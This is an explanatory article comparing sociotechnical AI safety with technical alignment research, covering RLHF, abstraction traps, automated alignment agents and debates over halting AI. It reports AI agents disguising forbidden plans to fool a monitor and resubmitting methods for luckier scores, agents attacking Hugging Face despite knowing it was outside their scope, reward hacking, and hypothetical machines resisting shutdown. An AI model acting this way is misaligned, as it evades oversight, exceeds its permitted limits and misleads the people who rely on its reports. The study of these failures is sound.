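# Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety compared with purely technical alignment research

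## What the two approaches are and how the field divided

There are two broad approaches to making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Technical alignment is research on making an AI model's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, by training, testing or inspecting the model. A sociotechnical approach treats safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice.

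The two approaches differ partly in scale. The model level includes only the model itself, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The system level adds the tools, operators and safeguards around the model. The societal level includes many such systems acting at once, in a society that changes in response to them. Most technical alignment work focuses on the model level, although some of it, such as work on filters and monitoring software, extends to the system level. Sociotechnical researchers usually start with the system or society and work down to the model when they need to.

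### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers medical questions, and a 60-year-old man asks it about tightness in his chest. Sociotechnical researchers and technical alignment researchers would both want him to get good help, but their day-to-day work would be very different.

| | Technical alignment | Sociotechnical approach |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | Whether the answers are accurate, whether the model admits doubt, whether it tells worried users what they want to hear, whether it behaves the same way outside a test | Who asks and what other care they can get, how they read the answers, what the company earns from longer conversations, who finds out when an answer does harm |
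| What they change | Training data, the scoring of answers during training, tests before release, tools for looking inside the model | The route to a human clinician, staffing, duties to report harm, liability, sometimes the decision to offer the service at all |
| What they count as success | The model does what its developers and users intend, on unfamiliar and hostile questions too | Fewer patients come to harm, and the harm does not fall mainly on people with no other source of care |

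A system can meet one standard of success and fail the other. The chatbot may correctly tell the man to call an ambulance, and he may ignore it because it gave him the same warning about heartburn last week, or because he cannot afford the ambulance. The answer would still be scored as good in a test of the model. In another clinic, the model may get the case wrong without harming the patient, because a nurse who reads every reply catches the mistake. She will miss more errors, though, if the model has learned to make them fluent and reassuring, and reporting rules will not make the model better at diagnosing heart problems.

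### How developers train a model on human feedback

Much of the argument between the two sides concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word on a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful or careful. RLHF is one way to give it that tendency. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe its three steps in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*.

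Researchers begin by collecting judgments. In the medical case, the model might write two answers to the same question, and a paid rater marks the better one. Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgments. It gives each answer a score, r. In the commonest version the developer assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

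Equal scores then mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of raters would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior, since without it the model tends to produce odd texts that the reward model overrates.

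That score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that developers train a system on in place of the goal people care about. Here people care about the patient's health, but the training rewards answers that raters are predicted to like. Raters may well prefer a warm, confident answer to a hesitant correct one.

RLHF also determines the alignment target, often without much discussion. An alignment target is whatever developers are trying to align a system with, such as instructions, intentions, preferences or agreed principles. In practice, RLHF's target is the raters' preferences. Valenzuela and Harding point out that these preferences depend on who is chosen to rate, which outputs they see and what they are instructed to look for. If the raters do not resemble the wider population, the finished model may serve groups missing from the rater pool worse than before. In Constitutional AI, a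 close relative of RLHF, a language model ranks the answers against a written list of principles, so the choice of principles replaces the choice of raters in setting the target. Some developers have experimented with asking the public for those principles.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute AI2, outlined the assumptions behind RLHF at the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe. The method assumes that people's preferences are stable over time and do not depend on context, that different users' preferences can be added up on a single numerical scale, and that more reward leads to better behaviour once the model is in use. He noted that companies keep most reward models private, which makes these assumptions hard for outsiders to check. Many participants thought that RLHF comes too late in a model's development.

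### From coal mines to abstraction traps

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a social research organisation in London, began a project on new working practices in industry. Coal was the country's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Mines had more machinery, but output had not risen to match. Men were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

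*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) recounts what Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, found in the coal mines. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had run the whole cycle of work at the coal face themselves. The new "longwall" method put large numbers of men along an extended face, gave each man one task, and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper described how the new machinery had disrupted the old work groups.

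Bamforth had also seen a remedy in the Haighmoor seam of his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners had rebuilt self-managing groups at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision, and Trist recalled low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity. The coal industry's regional board stopped the research. It feared that more autonomous groups would shift power, and it objected even to a mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 paper.

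Better evidence came later from Durham, where the Tavistock team found groups of 40 to 50 men running a conventional longwall by themselves, which the industry had thought impossible. Their output was 25% higher than at a face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel but the usual organisation, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as common. This is a matched comparison reported by the idea's own advocates, so it is much weaker than a controlled trial. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it had other priorities and took no action.

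Drawing on the mines, Trist proposed that people should design machinery and the organisation of work jointly, looking for the best fit between them. Engineers had been organising work however the machinery seemed to require, and leaving managers to make up for the harm to workers afterwards with better pay or friendlier relations. The Durham miners had shown that the same equipment could be used under different ways of organising work, with very different results for safety.

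Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how people make and use knowledge and machines, also use the term "sociotechnical system" and apply it far beyond the workplace. In their account, a phone call depends on network companies, regulators and standards bodies as well as batteries and satellites. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The French engineers who designed them had thought about electrical sockets but not about how villages would share a generator or how people would meter and pay for the power.

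Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, brought this tradition to machine learning. They were writing about researchers who tried to make algorithms fair by giving fairness a mathematical definition, and their main example was the risk score that some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. They named five "abstraction traps", all of which come from cutting the social setting out of the problem:

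- The framing trap is a failure to model the entire system in which people want fairness to hold, the judge included.
- The portability trap catches designers who move a tool from one social setting to another, where it may mislead people or harm them.
- In the formalism trap, a formula stands in for the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which depends on procedure and context and which people continue to contest.
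- The ripple effect trap is a failure to see how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the institution that takes it up.
- Designers in the solutionism trap never consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

The framing trap shows the stakes most clearly. Suppose the developers of a risk score prove that if courts apply certain thresholds, the disparity between racial groups will not exceed a given limit. But judges sometimes override the score. If they do so more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the proof is correct and the software works as designed.

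Selbst and colleagues advised designers to draw the boundary of their abstraction around at least one technical and one social element, and to be explicit about which parts of the system a guarantee covers. They accepted that a boundary wide enough to include the whole social world would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Their advice is modest and usable, but it leaves the analyst to pick the social element that matters, and an analyst who picks badly will fall into the same trap even with the wider boundary.

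### From Wiener to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Technical alignment has separate origins. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt them. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the purpose they really want. His warning described the problem of proxy objectives decades before anyone could build a system that posed it seriously.

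The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the warning into a theory of catastrophe in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a machine with far more than human abilities whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it can use the matter they are made of, and it has a reason to resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom argues that the outcomes are so extreme that alignment research has to come before the technology. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI safety field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction.

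"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, turned concerns about AI safety into five problems that machine learning researchers could work on, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer (negative side effects). It might cover its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

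Distributional shift and the portability trap concern much the same accident, but the two traditions understand it differently. For a machine learning researcher, the factory floor is a new distribution of inputs, and the remedy is a model that handles it or detects that it cannot. Selbst and colleagues found such techniques inadequate because they represent a change of social context only as a change in the statistics of the data. Better statistics can help when a medical chatbot's patients are older than those in its training data. But if the chatbot is moved to a country where an ambulance costs a month's wages, the same answer affects patients differently, even if they ask exactly the same questions.

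Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields: fair machine learning, and the study of robots and vehicles that share control or space with people. They traced the differences to what each field feared. AI safety researchers feared extinction and developed forecasting and value alignment; fairness researchers feared inequity and wrote fairness criteria; and engineers of robots and vehicles feared accidents and worked on guarantees of control. Andrus and colleagues saw substantial overlaps between these fields but very little exchange. They thought AI safety lacked a historical sense and relied too heavily on thought experiments about paperclips, though they also saw it producing vigorous discussion of policy and ethics.

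### How the communities separated and met

By the early 2020s the field was divided socially as well as intellectually, between AI safety and a community often called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), which mostly studies harm from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller identify two complaints that keep them apart. The "distraction argument", from the ethics side, is that a preoccupation with unlikely future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harm that marginalised people suffer now. The "scoping argument", from the safety side, is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build anything from them. Both arguments rest on questionable assumptions, since attention to AI risk may not be a fixed sum and a remedy can be useful without fitting into a training pipeline.

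Valenzuela and Harding summarise an account by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the AI safety side has become an "epistemic culture", a community with its own terms, source texts and claims to knowledge. This community has close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now) and the rationalists (an online community devoted to better reasoning).

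Ahmed identified four activities that sustain this culture. Members meet and record what they know on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum functions partly as a journal, because it limits contributions to people whom its moderators judge to be experts. Forecasting, on sites such as Metaculus, motivates the research, since the field rests on the expectation of far more capable AI. It also attracts recruits whenever AI progresses faster than forecast. The research itself, which Ahmed considered the most important of the four, comes largely from AI companies and from nonprofits funded by effective altruist donors. Large cash prizes play a smaller part. This way of organising spreads ideas quickly, and Ahmed suggested that the FATE community could learn from it. However, people who do not share the vocabulary or the background find it hard to be heard.

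Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, explicitly called for a different approach in "AI safety on whose terms?", a short article published in *Science* in July 2023. They argued that technical safety work is necessary but not sufficient, and that no group of experts, including technologists, should decide alone which risks count and which values a safe system should follow.

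Lazar then helped organise the Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety, which brought together AI safety and FATE researchers from universities and companies at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023. Ahmed gave the opening talk. Lazar said that the best hope of setting goals like "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. The programme included Lambert's critique of RLHF and hazard analysis from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system.

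A talk by Dylan Hadfield-Mennell of MIT showed how close the two sides can come. He presented a theorem, proved with Simon Zhuang, that belongs to the core of technical alignment. It concerns a person who cares about several independent features of the world and a machine that optimises a proxy containing only some of them. Under mild assumptions, as the machine keeps optimising, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards. The machine in effect increases the features in the proxy by reducing the ones left out.

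Hadfield-Mennell then kept the mathematics but reinterpreted each feature as what a different person cares about. Under this interpretation, optimising an objective that leaves someone out makes that person worse off than before, rather than just denying them a share of the benefits. As Valenzuela and Harding observe, this turns a standard argument for worrying about misaligned machines into an argument for including more people in AI development. The audience reasonably objected that the theorem requires the features to be independent, and that the conclusion may not follow if they are not. In real systems they often are not. For example, a medical chatbot that improves for one group of patients may improve for others too.

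### How rarely the two groups write together

Roytburg and Miller measured the split in December 2025. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held from 2020 to 2025. Nine were general venues for machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They filtered the papers with hand-made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether each remaining paper belonged. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if its keywords came from only one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

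| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The network analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group, compared with about half if two groups of this size mixed at random. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one author from each group, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled at random over the same network.

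The last row of the table shows that about half of the authors with more than one paper have worked with both vocabularies, but the 83.1% figure doesn't seem to treat them as a separate group. It is exactly consistent with the study's separate percentages for safety and ethics authors (73.5% and 68.2%) if every link joins safety to safety, ethics to ethics or safety to ethics. Roytburg and Miller must then have either left the mixed authors out of this measure or assigned each of them to a side. The figure is good evidence that specialists keep to their own side, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

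The claim about fragile bridges is less secure. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results count authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. With shuffled labels, that share is still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the usual pattern of scientific co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics.

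The study also covers only formal conference papers, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, so it misses the forums where Ahmed found much of the AI safety conversation. The division between safety and ethics does not quite match the division between technical and sociotechnical work. A paper that proposes a new fairness metric counts as ethics but may be as purely technical as anything in alignment. Selbst and colleagues addressed their five traps to researchers who do this kind of work. A paper on how governments should license AI developers could count as safety, even though it is not technical.

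### Several meanings of "sociotechnical"

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed work on what they call sociotechnical alignment, the effort to make AI behaviour socially desirable. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the main archive of language-processing research, narrowed them by keyword, and had annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790. They kept 281 papers and found seven ways of framing the task.

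| What alignment means in these papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Combining and optimising people's preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultures | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Carrying alignment across languages | 21 |
| Factual and consistent dialogue | 17 |

In Dönmez and Falenska's review of 281 papers, annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align a model with, and their most frequent label was "underspecified". The papers also used "values", "morals", "norms" and "preferences" interchangeably, and often did not say whose judgments they represented. The search covered only one research community, and many of the papers may never use the word "sociotechnical", so the review is better evidence of confusion about goals than of how researchers in general use the term.

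Still, most papers in this literature study what a model writes, and the largest group optimises a model on preference data, which is the standard method of technical alignment. In the older sense, a sociotechnical study covers the whole system, as when Trist studied a mine with its miners and Selbst and colleagues studied a court with its judges. From here on, "sociotechnical" has this older meaning. Training the medical chatbot to respect its patients' customs is therefore technical alignment with a more carefully chosen target, while studying what happened to the clinic's nurses after the chatbot arrived is a sociotechnical approach.

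### What the two sides disagree about

Many papers and some research programmes are purely technical, but few researchers say that technical work alone will make AI safe. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed privacy, fairness, abuse and policy among the neighbouring problems that deserved attention. The best-known sociotechnical critics do not reject technical work. Lazar wants more of it, combined with social analysis, and Selbst and colleagues described most contributions to fair machine learning as excellent on their own terms.

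Researchers now disagree about how much danger would remain if developers could reliably make a model do what they intend, and about where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. People who agree on the first question can still disagree on the second. Someone may accept that institutions matter a great deal and still put technical alignment first, because societies have some experience of regulating dangerous industries and none of controlling a machine more capable than themselves. Someone else may think alignment is hard and necessary but expect companies under commercial pressure to leave good techniques unused, much as the Coal Board did with the Durham results.

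## The case for putting technical alignment first

Researchers who put technical alignment first think that every other safeguard would fail if the technical problem went unsolved, and that solving it would make many of the political problems easier. They can also cite experiments in which alignment research made measurable progress.

### If nobody knows how to align a very capable system

A regulator can forbid a clinic to use a medical chatbot that ignores its instructions, and the clinic can then buy a better one. But suppose a future system does research, writes software and runs businesses better than any person, and nobody knows how to give it aims compatible with human ones. Then the regulator has no safe version to approve, and even a company with the best intentions and the strictest oversight has none to release.

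People who make this argument see two ways to avoid the danger. Humanity can never build such systems, or it can find methods that make them safe and get every developer to use them. Both options need strong institutions. A ban would have to last indefinitely and withstand commercial pressure, because a system whose goals gave no weight to human welfare could still earn its owners a great deal of money before anything went wrong. Under the second option, institutions have no methods to enforce until researchers find some.

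Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a 2022 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He expected technical, political and moral obstacles, but thought it would be harder to work out how to aim an AGI at anything than to decide where to aim it.

The necessity argument assumes that such systems will be too powerful for people to correct after a mistake, and that they will not share human aims by default. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay on technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If that is right, institutions might be able to limit the damage, as they do with other hazards. The argument also doesn't show how much more alignment research is needed, since there could already be enough.

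### Rules need something to require

In an essay, the computer scientist Stephen Casper described AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge. One commenter replied with an analogy to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The strictest, at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), have sealed rooms, filtered air and pressurised suits. Some researchers still study potential pandemic viruses under much weaker precautions, but that does not mean inventing BSL-4 equipment was a waste of time. The commenter wanted one group to invent containment technology and make it cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to adopt it or argue against doing some experiments.

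A law that requires BSL-4 precautions works only if someone knows how to build a BSL-4 laboratory. Similarly, a law that forbids companies from releasing deceptive models would achieve little without a test for deception and a way to train it out. Better technology also makes such laws easier to pass, because companies have less excuse for leaving out a technique as it becomes cheaper and more reliable.

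Casper replied that he was glad BSL-4 laboratories exist and had never said alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He was criticizing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. He added that progress in alignment brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more dangerous.

His last point identifies a weakness in the analogy. A better-aligned model is usually a better product. RLHF, for example, makes a model more helpful as well as more careful. Alignment research therefore influences how much AI companies build and sell, whereas a better airlock does not make a virus more profitable. This is a reason to consider how each technique affects the market, but it does not undermine the commenter's main point.

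### Aligned AI as a help with politics

AI systems that are more capable than people and do what people intend might also help solve political problems. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, said that a good AI could help humanity coordinate to avoid nuclear war. Soares thought sufficient mastery of the technical problems might in principle substitute for solving the political ones. He recommended giving the first AGI simple, limited goals that would end the period of acute danger, and leaving the long-term future to a process that could reliably work out what to aim for.

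On this view, people fail to coordinate largely because they are not clever or competent enough, and much more intelligent systems would remove that obstacle. The institutional struggle that Casper describes would then last a few decades at most. It would make sense to spend that time getting the handover to such systems right, which involves many technical problems.

Casper replied that this disagreement depends on whether AI will become so powerful that ordinary institutions lose control and a small regime takes over. He thinks this is unlikely and warned that people can easily use the expectation of it to justify harmful actions.

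The leverage argument is much more convincing for some coordination problems than for others. Two countries may both want an arms treaty but fail to agree because neither can check that the other is complying. A trustworthy AI inspector could help them a great deal. But if both want the same territory, giving each government an AI aligned with it may only make them better at fighting over it. The help would also come late, since companies have to decide how carefully to build these systems before the systems can advise them.

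### AI agents that do alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence that researchers can measure and change a model's behaviour. In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

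The agents tackled ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), deception, obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and making claims that a given source does not support. The models they tried to improve were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The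 agent posted that result on a forum where the others could build on it.

The scores came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so the agents had to find methods that worked on every benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

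Scores rose on all ten failures, and the best methods also did well in further tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark that the agents never saw | The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten failures |
| Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns | The chosen method beat the original model in almost every case |
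| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The improvement on the unseen benchmark persisted |
| Comparison with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers | The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered |

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts on noisy tests. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that humans choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. The agents are much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

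In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that developers of open models have reported using. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the Petri score, so that score was no longer an independent check.

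The agents also cheated occasionally, and monitoring caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They noted that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

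### Errors that no benchmark would catch

The study is strong evidence that alignment research is tractable when a good test for the failure already exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no benchmarks to improve on. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour of training. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap because a developer could undo them while teaching the model something else.

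Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could persuade everyone that the next model is safe while containing a serious error that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent sabotages the work. They argue that alignment includes many important "fuzzy" tasks, for which people find it hard to judge whether an answer is right. No existing benchmark can establish whether a system more capable than its testers will remain honest, although one can establish whether a small model has become less sycophantic.

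The disagreement matters because some researchers hope to hand the whole problem over to AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to MIRI's pessimism, argues that AI systems could do far more research in a few months than the field has done so far. They could start by aligning a successor slightly more capable than themselves, which people could still trust, and continue from there, rather than having to align a vastly superior system immediately.

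The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine, then we likely still die* counters that this plan relies on untried methods and allows no second chance. The more of the work people hand to AI, the harder it is to tell whether the plan is working. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 tested only one very small step of this kind. On the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint scored 158.

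### Why the hard part may lie ahead

Soares would expect success with present models to mislead people. He thinks an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, so its skills will carry over to new situations but the good behaviour that developers trained into it will not.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which for a long time worked well at getting them to pass on their genes. Humans later became intelligent enough to understand genes, fly and land on the moon, but they never made spreading their genes their goal. Instead, they kept the old desires and invented contraception.

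Soares expects something similar in AI because competence and goals develop differently. A system can learn to think accurately from many different tasks, because mistakes about the world lead to failure whatever its goal. No comparable pressure moves its goals towards the ones its developers intended. Greater ability can even work against earlier safety training, because a more capable system, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, has a reason to resist being switched off.

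Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games to accept shutdown, avoid needless destruction and answer moral questions correctly. The training goes smoothly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields far beyond its training, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". Its skills keep improving, but it is no longer willing to accept shutdown.

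Soares predicted that better scores on alignment tests would create a false sense of security, so by his standards the results of Chen and colleagues provide little evidence about the hard part. This makes his theory difficult to test, as he admits. He said he might change his mind if scientists understood intelligence better, or if an AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify those thresholds in advance. Evolution is also only one example, and natural selection could not foresee problems or adjust its methods as engineers can. Soares grants that this gives humans a better chance, but he doubted that the proposals of the time made good use of this advantage.

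*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why technical alignment is hard, bases a similar warning on how developers train AI. It treats pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as safer than reinforcement learning, and argues that future systems will differ from current language models in ways that matter for safety. This is easier to investigate than a sudden turn because researchers can compare models trained in different ways. The essay also describes alignment as less intractable than Yudkowsky believes.

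### How MIRI came to call for a halt

MIRI spent years on technical alignment before moving to policy, and it now wants governments to stop AI development. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes MIRI's position that the only reasonable response to a live possibility of extinction is to halt AI development altogether until alignment has been solved.

Soares's essay suggests an explanation for this other than MIRI having adopted the sociotechnical view. He rejected the idea that alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and compared it to other sciences that humanity has mastered. He was pessimistic because he thought people would probably have to master alignment before they had much experience with general AI, since early mistakes could kill everyone. He also thought that almost nobody was working on the central difficulties, and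 that most people would not see the need until it was too late.

If alignment science needs decades and dangerous systems are only years away, adding researchers may not be enough, and the remaining option is to delay the systems. MIRI considers alignment the foremost problem, and this technical diagnosis leads it to make a political demand, a halt, its first priority for action.

### Casper's doubts about more alignment research

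Casper also supports slowing AI down, for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment, and that the greater danger comes from those who build and use AI. He told Shapira in June 2026 that recent failures, such as ChatGPT's excessive flattery of users in 2025, had causes that researchers understood by the end of 2023. He expects 10 or 100 catastrophes from people who ignored good practice or intended harm for every one caused by a responsible developer's honest mistake. He offered no count to support these guesses.

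Casper also objects to alignment research on the basis of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because people used more power when it became cheaper. Similarly, a technique that makes each AI system safer may encourage companies to build and deploy more systems, or more powerful ones. If the risk per system halves, the total risk rises by 50% when the number of systems triples, but falls by 25% when the number grows by only half.

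The argument therefore depends on how strongly companies respond, and Casper gave no measurements of that. He said he struggled to see how AI could be an exception. He would nevertheless halt research on automated alignment and on aligning systems smarter than humans if he could, which would rule out much of what Chen and colleagues hope to do next. He would keep work that removes dangerous abilities from models, which is part of his own research, and he wants stronger checks on the companies that control AI.

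Shapira thought the disagreement with Casper was mainly about whether humanity would get a second try. Casper agreed that he expects a more forgiving world than Shapira does. But he said that even a sudden AI takeover would probably start with someone who had not used the available safeguards. If so, better techniques would have done little to prevent it.

Casper's claim that present methods suffice looked weaker a month later, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. Casper could reply that ordinary containment should have stopped the agents, but present training had still not made them reliably stay within limits they recognised.

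### What the impossibility proofs establish

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, attacks the case from another side. He argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. (He also argues that alignment has no well-defined target and would not be enough to make society safe.)

Großmann draws some of his evidence from the theory of computation. A universal checker would take any AI system and report whether it meets a given alignment requirement on every possible input. For simple neural networks, in which information flows in one direction, he cites a proof that this problem is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is "undecidable", which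 means that no checker can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Testing does not avoid the difficulty, because a chatbot that answers a million questions well may still fail on the next one.

These are worst-case results. They show that no single method works for every system, but a method could still work for a particular one. No procedure can tell for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, yet anyone can see that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to check. If a medical chatbot can only choose from 200 replies that doctors have approved, its developers don't need to understand the model to guarantee that it will never send an unapproved one. They still cannot guarantee that it will choose the right reply for each patient. Großmann himself accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under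 restricted conditions.

A model may also behave well on every input even if nobody can prove it, and many people who put alignment first do not expect proof. Soares called the pursuit of provable guarantees for AGI silly and was willing to call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Großmann's theorems do not show that such a low standard cannot be met.

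Experiments have found that optimising a proxy objective more strongly can at first improve the result people want and then make it worse. They have also found that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training. Even rare failures add up when a system is widely used. A chatbot that fails once in a million conversations would fail 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

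Alignment research can reduce that rate but does not determine what rate is acceptable. MIRI's proposed halt has the same problem, because it might never end if "solved" meant a general guarantee. Its supporters therefore need to specify a lower standard and decide who would judge whether a system meets it.

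## The case for putting incentives and institutions first

The company that builds an AI system largely decides what failure rate is acceptable, and it also collects the revenue if it releases the system. Researchers who put incentives and institutions first expect this arrangement to end badly even if alignment research succeeds, because a developer can profit from a risk that falls almost entirely on other people.

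### A billion dollars and a one-in-a-million risk

In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger imagined being able to make $1 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He wanted to say he would refuse, but he thought that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly because other people would accept. He described existential risk as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides to impose it.

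A developer who considers only their own interests will deploy the system if

G > p × L

where G is the developer's gain, p is the probability of catastrophe, and L is the value that the developer puts on their own loss, including their life. A rule for society as a whole has to count everybody:

G + B > p × (L + H)

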